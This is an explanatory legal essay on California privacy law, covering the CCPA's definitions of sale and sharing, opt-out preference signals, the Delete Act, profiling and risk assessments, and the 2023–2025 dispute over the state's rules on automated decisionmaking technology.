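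The Attorney General argued that Sephora had sold its customers' data both by trading it for analytics and by trading it for advertising opportunities. Sephora could have relied on the service-provider exception if it had signed contracts restricting what the tracking companies did with the data, but the complaint alleged that it had no valid ones. Under this theory, using tracking code was not always a sale, but the retailer had to have the right contract or offer an opt-out.

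Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. It also had to tell customers that it sells personal information, let them opt out (including by browser signal), make its service-provider contracts comply with the CCPA, and report to the Attorney General on its progress. The company did not admit wrongdoing. It said that it had used the data strictly for "Sephora experiences" and that the CCPA does not define a sale in the traditional sense.

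Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the theory, and another company could still contest it. But the Attorney General had shown that he would treat ordinary advertising technology as a sale, and few retailers would want to pay for a lawsuit to challenge him.

### How "sharing" changed the law

Voters had already changed the definition by the time of the Sephora settlement, but the change did not take effect until January 2023. Proposition 24 gives people the right to stop a business from "sharing" their data, whether or not the business receives anything in return. The right covers "cross-context behavioral advertising", which targets people based on what they did on other companies' websites, apps or services. The pram shop therefore shares a visitor's data when it lets an advertising company follow her to a news site.

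The measure also prevented companies from acting as service providers for this kind of advertising. The amended list of business purposes from the California Legislature still includes analytics, but it now covers advertising services "except for cross-context behavioral advertising". An advertising company that tracks people across websites for a shop is therefore a third party, even if its contract calls it a service provider. The agency's regulations give the example of a clothing company that advertises on a social network. The network can act as a service provider if it shows the adverts to a broad group, such as women aged 18 to 30 in Los Angeles, but not if it uses the company's list of email addresses to find particular customers.

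Supporters of the measure presented this as a clarification. The findings in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020) state that the 2018 law already let people stop businesses from selling their information for adverts that follow them from one website to another. This lends some support to the Attorney General's reading of the older law, but voters in 2020 could not decide what legislators had meant two years earlier. A company could also argue that the new word would have been unnecessary if "sale" had already covered the practice.

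Proposition 24 kept the old definition of sale alongside the new definition of sharing. Whether a business sells data when it transfers it for purposes other than cross-context advertising still depends on what counts as valuable consideration. The California Legislature's *Minimization of Consumer Data Processing Act*, a bill from the 2019–2020 session, would have replaced "sell" with "share" as the law's defined term, but it did not pass.

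Analytics is the hardest of these cases. Suppose the pram shop uses a free tool that reports how visitors move around its site. If the company behind the tool uses the data only for the shop, it is a service provider. If it adds the visits to profiles that it sells to insurers, the shop has almost certainly made a sale. But many providers also use their clients' data to improve their own products, and the agency's regulations allow some of this. An email-marketing company can study how one shop's customers respond to emails and offer the improved service to everyone, though it cannot use that shop's mailing list for another client. A provider could probably train a prediction model on the shop's data under the same rule. It is less clear when using a model that has learned patterns from one client's customers counts as using their data to serve another client.

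### Opt-out preference signals

A right to opt out of sale and sharing is of little use to someone who has to find a separate link on every website. An opt-out preference signal sends the opt-out to each site automatically. Global Privacy Control (GPC), the best-known signal, adds a short line to the browser's requests and sets a value that code on the page can read.

The Attorney General adopted the first rules on opt-out preference signals in August 2020, before Global Privacy Control (GPC) existed. According to Kim and Grenda's *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (2026), technologists developed GPC that October, and then-Attorney General Xavier Becerra accepted it in January 2021 as meeting the legal requirements. The California Privacy Protection Agency counts at least a dozen states, including California, that now require businesses to honour such signals.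 Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to confirm to consumers that they have processed an opt-out, including one sent by signal, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations*.

A business that receives an opt-out signal must stop selling and sharing data linked to that browser or device, including data in any profile it associates with them. This covers pseudonymous profiles, which identify a person by a label such as "user1234" instead of a name. Advertising companies keep many of their profiles in this form, so without the rule a business could honour the signal for a named customer but keep selling the profile that advertisers use. If the business knows who the consumer is, it must also apply the signal to all the data it holds about her, including data it sells offline.

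The difficult cases concern what a business knows. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026) works through several:

- Caleb visits a site with the signal on but does not log in, and the business cannot connect his browser to his account. It must stop sharing data tied to the browser, but it does not have to change how it treats the account.
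- Noelle is logged in to a shop whose settings allow sales by default. The signal overrides those settings. The shop may tell her about the conflict and ask for her consent, but it must honour the signal unless she agrees to the sale or sharing.
- Angela sends the signal while logged in and later uses a second device that does not send it. The shop may not treat the missing signal as permission to start selling again.

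The rules on opt-out signals are looser for loyalty schemes. If a scheme requires members to allow the sale of their data, the business may ask a member who sends the signal whether she wants to leave the scheme. If she does not confirm that she does, the business may ignore the signal for that scheme. A shopper who always has the signal on may therefore still have data about her purchases sold through a discount card.

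On 4 December 2026, the agency opened formal rulemaking on proposed text dated 8 October. It will take comments until 20 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, 2026). The proposal would name GPC in the regulations and clarify how signals apply to pseudonymous profiles and to cookie syncing, in which two companies match their identification numbers for the same browser to combine their data. The Attorney General already takes a strict view of linked devices. The law firm WSGR reads his February 2026 settlement with Disney as requiring a business that links a person's devices for advertising to honour that person's opt-out on all of them.

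The proposal would also require businesses to honour an opt-out signal before they run any tracking code that sells or shares data. The existing rules require them to act "as soon as feasibly possible" and within 15 business days. Tracking code can send data within a second of a page opening, so a company that takes the full 15 business days may have passed on weeks of browsing data. It must tell the recipients about the opt-out, but they already have the data. According to WSGR, the agency thinks that a company already breaks the existing rule if it ignores the signal at first and tries to correct this later. That seems right for websites, since the signal arrives with the browser's first request and software can check it before loading anything else.

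Industry reactions have been mixed. The Network Advertising Initiative's *Development of Opt-Out Preference Signal regulations* (2025) supported new rules but asked the agency to ensure that signals represent "authentic consumer choices". The concern makes some sense, because a browser that sent the signal without asking would opt out people who had never considered it. The rules deal with this only partly. The company behind a signal must make clear to users that the signal opts them out of sale and sharing, but it does not have to mention California. In April 2026 data brokers, trade groups and online platforms largely asked for non-binding guidance instead of new rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Prefer California Opt-Out Guidance Instead of Rules* (2026).

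### The Delete Act and data brokers

Opt-out signals don't help much against data brokers, because a broker may buy someone's data without any contact with her browser. She may not know which brokers to write to. An opt-out also doesn't undo earlier sales, so a broker that bought her profile last year can keep it. A deletion request goes further. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations require a business that deletes a consumer's data to tell the third parties to which it sold or shared the data to delete it too, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But this works only if she can identify the business that sold the data.

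The Delete Act, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, lets a California resident use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete her data. It required the state's privacy agency to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to consumers on 1 January 2026. Residents submit details such as an email address or phone number. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the lists of requests, compare them with their own records and delete what they hold on the people who match. They must also keep deleting new data about those people and may not sell or share it. If a broker cannot verify a request well enough to delete the data, it must treat the request as an opt-out.

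WSGR notes that a business can become a data broker under the act by knowingly collecting and selling data about just one person with whom it has no direct relationship. By 7 August, a week after the duty began, DROP had received about 450,000 deletion requests. About 600 brokers had registered, and nearly 30% of them were already processing requests. The others may still have been on time, since they had 45 days to download the lists and another 45 to report back.

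Brokers must check the platform at least every 45 days. AB 883, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026, shortens this to 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The penalty for delay is $200 per request per day, with no grace period, so a broker that ignored 100,000 requests would owe $20 million a day.

For profiling, the Delete Act probably matters more than any single opt-out. Brokers sell inferences such as "expecting a baby" or "struggling with debt" to companies that have had no dealings with the person. The act covers personal information related to the consumer, so it should cover these inferences even if the broker made them itself. However, brokers can keep data that the act exempts, such as certain public records, and a broker that fails to register is hard to find. The act also does not cover data that a shop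 gathers from its own customers.

### Profiling without a sale

The right to opt out of sale and sharing applies only when a business discloses personal information to a third party. A company that collects data itself, draws its own inferences and uses them internally does not have to stop when someone opts out.

For example, a large retailer might have a website, a loyalty card and a team that builds prediction models. A customer with GPC turned on logs in and buys unscented lotion and vitamins. She hasn't joined any scheme that requires her to allow sales of her data. The retailer uses her data in several ways, and the signal affects only some of them.

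| What the retailer does | Must it stop? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets an advertising company follow her to other websites | Yes | This is sharing, even if nobody pays |
| Swaps its list of likely new parents for a toy maker's customer list | Yes | This is a sale, because each list pays for the other |
| Hires a contractor to score her, only for the retailer's own use | No | The contractor is a service provider |
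| Predicts that she is pregnant and emails her offers | No | No third party receives her data |
| Uses the score to choose which brands' adverts she sees on its own site | No | The brands pay for the space but never receive her data |

The retailer earns money from her profile when it sells advertising space on its own site, much as it would by selling the profile. A toy maker might pay extra to reach "likely new parents", and the retailer can show them the toy maker's advert without naming them. Because the retailer does the matching itself, it has not sold personal information, as it would have if it had sent the toy maker a list of those customers.

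The customer would keep her other rights over the score, but the opt-out would not stop the retailer from predicting what she will buy, how much she will pay or whether she is about to switch to a competitor. A European retailer would need a legal ground to build such a profile. The 2024 draft rules from California's agency would have let people refuse advertising based on a company's own data, according to Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024), but the agency dropped that proposal.

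This limit favours companies that already have a lot of data. A small shop knows little about a first-time visitor unless it gets data from an advertising company or a broker, and opt-outs make that data scarcer. A retailer with millions of loyalty-card holders already has years of purchase records. If many Californians opt out, the retailer may lose some income from selling data, but its own profiles become more valuable to advertisers who can no longer buy similar ones elsewhere.

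## Profiling, and whether the law gives a right against it

A company can draw an inference about someone, keep it in a profile, and use it to make a decision. People often call all three "profiling", but the CCPA treats each differently.

Suppose a parcel company puts trackers in its vans. Software analyses how one driver brakes, where she stops and when she rests, and predicts that she will probably resign within six months. The company saves the label "likely to leave" in her personnel file. When a supervisor's job comes up, the software drops her from the list of candidates, and no manager reviews the list.

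Each of these acts can happen without the others. The company could make the prediction and discard it at once, or buy the label from another firm instead of predicting it. It could also choose the supervisor by length of service and never look at the label.

| Act | What the driver can do | What she cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring that she will resign | Find out why the company uses her data; limit its use of sensitive data, such as her precise location | Forbid predictions from other data, such as how she brakes |
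| Keeping the label | See it, ask for a correction and stop its sale or sharing; from 2027 she can probably have it deleted, with exceptions | Stop the company from making the same prediction again |
| Dropping her from the list | From 2027, use the new rights over automated decisions | Use those rights if a manager properly reviews the output and makes the decision |

Most of the driver's rights therefore concern the stored label. The right to limit the use of sensitive data comes closest to a right against the inference itself, but its effect depends on what data the company uses. If the software can make the same prediction from braking and break times alone, limiting the use of her location will not prevent it.

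### What the 2018 text did

The 2018 text mentioned profiles in two places: the clause that counts inferences as personal information, and the list of "business purposes". The list included short-term use, provided that nobody used the data to build a profile of the consumer. This condition did not ban profiles, because other purposes on the list, such as marketing, had no such condition.

A consumer could therefore ask to see her profile and stop the business from selling it, but could not refuse to be profiled. If a business had collected data for deliveries and wanted to use it to predict who would cancel a subscription, it had to give notice of the new purpose but did not have to let consumers opt out.

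The act's findings list the five rights that legislators meant to secure, and the only one that lets people refuse anything is the right to say no to the sale of their personal information. The findings also describe privacy as the ability to control the "use, including the sale" of personal information, which could support a broader reading, as could the act's requirement that courts interpret it liberally. The act listed seven areas in which the Attorney General should write rules, and automated decisions were not among them. The Attorney General could write other rules to further the act's purposes, but a new right to refuse profiling would have been hard to justify on that basis.

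### Why commentators read the law so differently

Within two weeks of the governor signing the law, Bloomberg Law's *California's New, GDPR-Like Privacy Law Is A Game-Changer* (2018) reported that many people were calling it "GDPR-like". Democracy Journal's *Democracy and Technology* later reported that many had also called it "the American GDPR".

This reading relied heavily on the definition of personal information. Internet Policy Review's *Dream of Californication* considered it as broad as the European one. DataGuidance and Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing privacy laws*, a guide for companies, noted that only the CCPA mentions inferences explicitly. The right to know also resembles the European right of access. Unlike most American privacy laws, the CCPA applies across industries.

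Companies probably also saw the laws as similar because many had only just prepared for the GDPR, and answering a request under either law required them to find all the data they held about a person.

Critics focused more on which practices people could stop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital-rights group, objected that the act did not require companies to get consent before collecting data or let people opt out of collection. Adults could opt out only of the sale of their data. King (2019), in *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, criticised the law for perpetuating a "notice and consent framework" that King considered fundamentally flawed. King prepared the comments with Jana Gooth, a German lawyer who had worked on the GDPR for the European Parliament.

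Neither description of the law was quite right. The broad reading was right about the definition and about access, and the Attorney General's 2022 opinion on inferences later strengthened both points. But this does not mean the law controlled profiling as the GDPR does, because the definition only determines which information the rights apply to and does not add any rights.

DataGuidance and Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the 2018 text defines "processing" much as the GDPR does, as any operation performed on personal data, but uses the term only in its definitions section. This helps to explain the difference. Legislators copied a concept central to European law, even keeping the European term "personal data" where the rest of the act generally says "personal information", but attached no duties to it. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for any processing, which includes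 profiling. In the 2018 text, the duties applied when a business collected, sold or disclosed information.

The CCPA applies by its own terms to the "collection and sale" of personal information, so calling it a law about data sales went too far. A company that collected personal information but never sold any still had to answer requests to see and delete it. The critics were right, however, that the only opt-out concerned sales and that collection required notice but not consent.

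The opt-out model was also a deliberate choice. Alastair Mactaggart, who led the original initiative, told a US Senate committee that he had considered the European approach but feared that consent would be a false choice with companies like Google, Facebook or Amazon, because most people would just click "I agree". He overstated the difference by saying the GDPR requires consent for all processing, when it also accepts other legal grounds. But his point about consent is good. It also applies to EFF's proposal that companies get consent before collecting data, and EFF itself warned of "consent fatigue".

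Even EFF's long list of proposed changes did not include a right to refuse profiling. The consent rule it proposed would have helped people keep their data from companies. But someone who agreed to let a shop record her purchases would not necessarily have had a say in what the shop inferred from them.

The speed of drafting probably added to the confusion. In *A Privacy Bomb Is About to Be Dropped on the California Economy* (2018), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the bill an omnibus law that was impossible to summarise in soundbites. *An Introduction to the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* (2018), also by Goldman, described the law as "insanely complicated" and poorly drafted after only a week of deliberation. In 2021, Voss still urged readers to understand both laws in *The CCPA and the GDPR Are Not the Same*.

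By then voters had approved Proposition 24, which made the critics' description less accurate. The amended law also limits how a business may use data internally, and it mentions profiling by name.

### The 2020 definition of profiling

Under Proposition 24, profiling means using automated processing of personal information to evaluate something about a person. The definition mentions in particular analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. The wording closely follows the GDPR's.

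The processing has to be automated, so a manager who reads the driver's file and forms an opinion of her is not profiling her. But it does not have to involve artificial intelligence, and a simple formula that marks a customer as "unreliable" after two late payments would qualify. The processing must also evaluate the person. A shop that looks up a customer's address to send a parcel is not profiling her, but it probably is if it uses the address to estimate her income.

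Profiling does not have to lead to a decision or a stored profile. If a website rates a visitor's interest in a product, chooses a picture to show her and discards the rating a second later, it has still profiled her, although there may be nothing left for her to see if she asks for her data.

The statute lets regulators define profiling further, and the California Privacy Protection Agency has done so. Its regulations add intelligence, ability, aptitude and predispositions to the definition, all of which the 2018 clause on inferences already listed. They also specify that health includes mental health.

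### A right, or an instruction to write one

A definition imposes no duties by itself. Apart from the definition, the important reference to profiling in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* is in a list of rules that regulators must write. These include rules on "access and opt-out rights" over businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology, "including profiling". A business answering an access request must give meaningful information about the logic involved and describe the likely outcome for the consumer.

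Some commentators concluded that the measure itself gave people a right to refuse profiling. *What is profiling in the California Privacy Rights Act?*, a guide from the cookie-consent software company CookieYes, said that consumers had a right to opt out of profiling based on data about matters such as their health or economic situation. The guide quoted the statutory definition but used an ellipsis in place of the words that let regulators define profiling further.

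The argument for an existing right is that regulators can only "govern" rights that people already have. Official descriptions of the final rules give this argument some support. The agency's rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, refers to rules that "implemented" consumers' rights to access and opt out of automated decisionmaking technology. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) uses "specify". But an agency could use either word about rights that the statute had told it to create.

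The structure of the statute suggests that it orders regulators to create a right against profiling rather than creating one itself. The sections that create rights typically begin by saying that a consumer "shall have the right" to something. Proposition 24 added sections like this for correcting information and for limiting the use of sensitive data. The law firm Cooley lists all the sections that the measure added, and none of them creates a right to refuse profiling or automated decisions. The clause on automated decisions appears only among the instructions to regulators, and it doesn't state which decisions people can refuse, when they can do so or what exceptions apply.

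The agency's regulations also treat these rights differently. They refer only to the statute for the rights to know, delete, correct and limit, and for the right to opt out of sale and sharing. For the rights to access and opt out of automated decisionmaking technology, they refer both to the statute's rulemaking clause and to Article 11 of the regulations, which sets out the details.

The agency gave businesses until January 2027 to comply, which is another reason to doubt that the right already existed. Proposition 24's other new rights began in January 2023. If the measure had also given people a right to refuse profiling, businesses should have had to honour it from about then, and the agency would have had little basis for setting the later date.

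Proposition 24 is therefore better read as ordering regulators to create the right. The clause is still in the rulemaking section, according to *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. AB 1170 re-enacted the clause in 2025, but the bill's purpose was to maintain the state's legal codes, so the re-enactment is weak evidence of what legislators thought the clause meant.

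In the clause, voters still told regulators to provide for access and opt-out rights, so a refusal to write any rules would have been hard to defend. The extent of those rights was more open to disagreement, because "including profiling" could mean that all profiling counts as automated decisionmaking, or that profiling counts only when a business uses it to make a decision.

The agency chose the narrower meaning after a dispute that lasted from 2023 to 2025. Its definition of automated decisionmaking technology covers profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. The driver may therefore have rights over the software that dropped her from the list, but she cannot use them to stop the company from predicting that she will resign.

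Because the details are in regulations, the agency could also change them without a new statute, as long as it stayed within the voters' instruction. A future board could let people refuse more kinds of profiling. It could also narrow the right, which would be harder if voters had written the right into the law themselves.

### Limits that do not depend on a request

Proposition 24 also limits profiling by requiring businesses to use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. The agency's regulations explain how to judge whether a consumer would expect a particular use. The factors include the consumer's relationship with the business, the type and source of the data, how clearly the business explained its plans, and whether the consumer could tell that other companies were involved.

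In one example from the regulations, users of a torch app would not expect it to collect their location. In another, a cloud storage company wants to use its customers' data to develop an unrelated facial-recognition service. The regulations describe the link between that purpose and what customers expect from a storage service as weak. The company would probably need its customers' consent for this use.

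The parcel company might have trouble complying with this rule. Its drivers would expect it to use location data to plan routes and perhaps to investigate accidents, but they might not expect it to use the data to predict who will resign. The company could reply that it announced the plan prominently when it fitted the trackers. Clear notice can make a use more expected, which weakens the rule as a limit on profiling. But the use must still be proportionate, which depends partly on its possible harm to the drivers and on what the company does to reduce that harm.

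### When a company must assess the risks of profiling

The agency's regulations also require businesses to complete a risk assessment before starting certain activities. Earlier drafts applied this duty to a broad category called "extensive profiling", which included profiling in public places and for behavioural advertising. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed that term and replaced parts of the category with narrower rules. The narrower rules cover some profiling even if it never leads to an automated decision.

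One rule requires a business to assess the risks of using automated processing to infer traits from "systematic observation" of workers, independent contractors, students, or people applying for jobs or educational programmes. Systematic observation is methodical and either regular or continuous, for example through location trackers, video recording or Wi-Fi tracking. The traits are broadly those in the definition of profiling.

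The parcel company's prediction that a worker will resign falls under this rule, because it is an inference about at least one of behaviour, interests or predispositions. The company might object that the regulations exclude a worker's interest in other jobs from "performance at work", but the rule does not depend on that category alone.

The rules are less clear for job interviews. The regulations give the example of an employer that records interviews and lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire. The employer must do an assessment because the software makes a significant decision without human involvement. If a manager used the software's output but made the decision herself, an assessment would be required only on another ground. Recording the interview might not be enough, because one short interview may not count as regular or continuous observation, even though the regulations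 list video recording as an example of such observation.

A separate rule applies when a business infers someone's traits from their presence in a sensitive location. Sensitive locations include healthcare facilities, pharmacies, domestic violence shelters, food pantries, schools, union offices, political party offices and places of worship. The rule does not apply if the business uses the information only to deliver goods or transport someone there.

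The list of sensitive locations leaves out some revealing places, such as casinos and gay bars. But a business that processes precise location data normally needs an assessment anyway, because precise location is itself sensitive personal information. The sensitive-location rule probably matters most when a business learns about a visit from other data, such as a card payment at a pharmacy.

The training rule covers businesses that use personal information to train certain systems, including those that will make significant decisions without human involvement and those that recognise faces or emotions, verify identity, or profile people from physical characteristics such as voice or gestures. The duty applies even if the business only plans to let others use the system for these purposes. The agency dropped earlier wording about generative models and deepfakes.

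Businesses must also assess the risks of selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for significant decisions. Together, these rules do not cover all profiling.

| What the business does | Does it need an assessment? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts from van trackers which drivers will resign | Yes | It infers traits from systematic observation of workers |
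| Infers someone's religion from visits to a mosque | Yes | A place of worship is a sensitive location |
| Trains software on old applications so that it can hire people without human review | Yes | It trains technology for a significant decision |
| Predicts from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant | Probably | The prediction concerns her health, which makes it sensitive |
| Predicts from ordinary purchases how much a customer would pay | No, if it does not sell or share her data | Customers are not covered by the rule on observing workers |
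| Trains a model to recommend books from past purchases | No, if it uses no sensitive data | Recommending a book is not a significant decision |

### What an assessment contains and who sees it

In an assessment, the business has to decide whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits to them, the business and the public. It must work out:

- its specific purpose, which cannot be something vague like "to improve our services"
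- what personal information it will use, including the minimum it needs
- where the data comes from, how long the business will keep it, roughly how many people it concerns and who else will receive it
- the benefits of the processing
- the possible harm to privacy and what would cause it
- any safeguards it plans to use
- whether it will go ahead

If the business uses automated technology to make significant decisions, it must also describe the technology's logic, its limitations and how the business will use the output. The regulations' examples of harm include discrimination, stigma, and charging people more or paying them less because of profiling.

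Employees whose jobs involve the processing must contribute to the assessment. The business may also consult outsiders, such as experts on bias or some of the people it plans to profile. Someone with authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment.

The business must identify the benefits and harms but does not have to include them in its formal risk assessment report. The report covers the purpose, data, operations, safeguards and final decision, along with who contributed and who approved it. A regulator who reads the report might therefore learn that the parcel company decided to go ahead, but not how it weighed the drivers' privacy against its own interests.

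The regulations state that the goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. But the business does the weighing, and the section on goals does not expressly require it to stop if the risks are greater. The agency could still argue that such processing breaks the separate rule on proportionality.

A business that was already doing a covered activity when the rules took effect in January 2026 has until 31 December 2027 to complete its assessment. A business must assess a new activity before starting it. It must also review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose or a new kind of harm.

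Businesses must send the agency a summary that lists how many assessments they carried out for each type of activity and which categories of personal information these involved. A senior executive must confirm under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The agency or the Attorney General can ask for the full assessment reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to provide them.

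The regulations do not give the people concerned a right to see an assessment, and businesses do not have to publish one. The driver could complain to the agency, which might then ask the parcel company for its report. She and her colleagues could also complain to the company. If they made numerous complaints about privacy risks, the company might have to update its assessment, because the regulations list such complaints as an example of what may count as a material change.

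## The dispute over how much profiling the rules should reach

Under the rules the agency proposed in November 2024, the parcel company's driver could have opted out of some workplace profiling, with exceptions, even if the company never used the results to make a decision about her. The text that the board adopted in July 2025 omitted that opt-out and several others. Business groups had argued that the agency had no authority to go so far. Labour, consumer and privacy groups thought the cuts left too little of what voters had approved in 2020.

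### How the rules shrank

The agency published its first draft rules on automated decisions in November 2023. They covered technology that made a decision or helped a person make one. They would have let workers, students and people in public places opt out of profiling, and they listed advertising and AI training as options for the board to discuss. During 2024 the agency added "substantially", after which technology that helped a person decide would count only if its output was a key factor in the decision.

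The board voted 4–1 that November to begin formal rulemaking. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, voted against. The agency extended the comment period to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires, and published a much narrower text on 9 May. After another round of comments, it made no further substantive changes, and the board adopted the rules on 24 July.

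California agencies must explain the changes they make to a proposed regulation. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) did so in its Final Statement of Reasons.

| Element | Proposal of November 2024 | Text adopted in July 2025 | The agency's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The verb | Technology that replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decisionmaking | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" it | To focus on a higher-risk use, simplify the rules and match other jurisdictions |
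| Decisions covered | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, and essential goods and services | Insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services removed | To simplify the rules by covering fewer decisions |
| Behavioural advertising | An opt-out and a risk assessment, even for adverts based on a company's own data | No separate opt-out or assessment | To reduce the activities covered and the number of assessments |
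| Profiling in public places | An opt-out and a risk assessment | No opt-out; an assessment only for inferences from presence in a sensitive location | To simplify the rules and focus on places with significant privacy risks |
| AI training | An opt-out and a broad duty to assess risks | No opt-out; an assessment only if the business intends certain uses | To simplify the rules and focus on some of the highest-risk training |
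| Notice after an adverse decision | The business had to send one | No such notice | To reduce the number of notices, since people still receive one before the technology is used |

The agency repeatedly wrote that it was simplifying implementation "at this time". It added that it may revisit the definition of automated decisionmaking technology, the list of significant decisions and the threshold for applying the rules. Narrowing that threshold had removed the opt-outs for advertising, public places, training and workplace profiling. The agency did not say that it may revisit the notice after an adverse decision.

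Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A decision that no person reviews probably carries more risk, which supports the change of verb. But simplicity alone does not explain why the rules should cover a refused loan and not a refused insurance policy, although state insurance law already governs some of insurers' data. The reason for dropping the adverse-decision notice is weaker still, because a notice given before a company uses the technology cannot include the outcome of the decision.

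### The argument that the agency lacked authority

The California Chamber of Commerce set out the case against the proposal in detail in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a letter to the agency. A California regulation is invalid if it conflicts with the statute that authorises it, so courts must strike down rules that, in the wording the Chamber quoted, "alter or amend the statute or enlarge or impair its scope".

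The Chamber first argued that Proposition 24 concerns privacy and never mentions artificial intelligence. The proposal nevertheless treated AI as a separate technology to regulate. It would also have required some businesses to test their systems for discrimination, train staff and write technical documents for other companies, which the Chamber compared to duties in the European Union's and Colorado's AI laws. Mactaggart had made a similar argument to the board in November 2024. He described automated decisionmaking as "just a tool" that does not inherently affect privacy, and said the drafters had deliberately left it out of the measure's clause on risk assessments. He also warned that the definition was so broad that almost any business that used software could be required to do an assessment.

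The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* answers comments on the narrower text of May 2025, many of which repeated the Chamber's arguments. The agency replied that the CCPA requires it to write rules on access and opt-out rights for automated decisionmaking technology, and separately lets it adopt other rules that further the law's purposes. It added that it had chosen to remove the references to AI, and that the rules would still apply to any AI system that met the definition.

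The agency is right that a technology does not fall outside its authority just because people call it AI. The Chamber had a stronger case against some of the specific duties. Testing hiring software for discrimination is worthwhile, but it is hard to see how it helps people use their rights to access their data or opt out. The agency dropped much of this testing from the final rules.

The Chamber also argued that "automated decisionmaking" must mean technology that makes a decision by itself, so a decision that a person can overturn is not automated. It gave the example of software that checks a benefits application for missing parts so that a case manager can ask for them. It argued that training a system is even further outside the statute because training does not decide anything about a particular person.

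In response to a similar comment, the California Privacy Protection Agency said that the statute does not refer to "solely" automated decisions and that it counts profiling as part of automated decisionmaking technology. This is a strong reply, because profiling as voters defined it does not have to lead to a decision.

The Chamber went further and argued that the statute provides no separate right to opt out of automated decisions. It said the agency could only explain how the existing opt-outs, such as those for sale and sensitive data, apply when a business uses automated technology. But a business must already honour an opt-out of sale whatever technology it uses, so under this reading the clause adds very little to the law. The Chamber was still willing to accept an opt-out for significant decisions made without human involvement, reasoning that such decisions often use sensitive data.

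### Advertising to a company's own customers

The argument about authority was most persuasive on advertising. Proposition 24 lets people stop businesses from sharing their data for ads based on their activity across different companies' sites. The November 2024 proposal would also have let them refuse ads based on their activity on one company's own site. The Chamber argued that voters had carefully limited this right and that the agency could not replace it with a much wider one.

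It gave the example of a grocery shop that offers pet food to a customer who regularly buys pet products. The customer would expect such an offer and might welcome it. Mactaggart told the board that stopping such adverts "was never, and is not the intention of the bill". Another board member, Jeffrey Worthe, called the limit on them a "pretty strange restriction". The technology trade group CCIA said, in comments that the California Privacy Protection Agency published, that an advert does not itself make a decision about anyone.

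Agency staff had compared the proposed opt-out to existing laws that let people refuse marketing emails and texts. The Chamber replied that those laws regulate how a company contacts someone, while the proposal regulated what information the company could use to choose its message. It also raised the First Amendment, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

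There were arguments for the proposal. The statutory definition of profiling includes predicting someone's preferences, interests and behaviour, which is much of what advertisers do. A right over how a company uses its own data could also coexist with the right to opt out of sharing. Still, a court might doubt that voters who had set a specific limit on advertising rights also meant to let regulators remove that limit under a general clause.

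Mactaggart's recollections would probably carry less weight with a court than they did with the agency's board. California judges interpret a ballot measure by asking what voters intended, and most voters could not have known what its drafter had in mind. The agency avoided the issue by dropping the advertising opt-out without conceding that it lacked authority.

### Legislators and the governor

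The Chamber also objected to five unelected board members making policy of this importance. In 2024 the Legislature passed several laws on AI without giving the agency power to write rules under any of them. It also considered AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decisions with important consequences. Legislators removed the agency's role from that bill, which then failed. The Chamber accused the agency of trying to enact by regulation what elected representatives had rejected or abandoned.

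Other business groups agreed. In a January 2025 letter that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published, a coalition of business associations asked the agency to withdraw the rules and work with the governor and the Legislature on less costly ones. The following month, a group of state legislators urged the agency's board in a letter to keep to the privacy issues in Proposition 24 and leave general AI policy to them.

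The agency replied that the CCPA had already delegated this task to it, that it had consulted widely before proposing the rules, and that it looked forward to working with the governor and legislators on future policy. The point about delegation is a good legal answer, because a failed bill does not cancel an instruction already in force, and voters gave this one directly. But the Chamber's objection also had political force, since the agency would have struggled to defend broad rules that the governor and many legislators disliked.

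Governor Gavin Newsom had called for a "measured approach" to AI in 2023 so that California could remain the world leader in the technology. In April 2025 he wrote to the board, warning that the proposed rules could have unintended consequences and impose large costs. He welcomed the board's decision earlier that month to have staff narrow them. His letter came too late to have prompted that decision, but it probably made the board less likely to return to the broader text. The agency later said its requirements aligned with the efforts of the governor and the Legislature.

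### The complaint that the cuts went too far

Consumer groups wanted the rules to reach decisions that people and machines make together. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, supported the rulemaking and pointed to high-stakes decisions that companies make "with the help of" automated systems. The phrase "substantially facilitates" would have covered many such decisions, but it was hard to apply. In *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum asked the agency to clarify the phrase and focus on the highest-risk uses.

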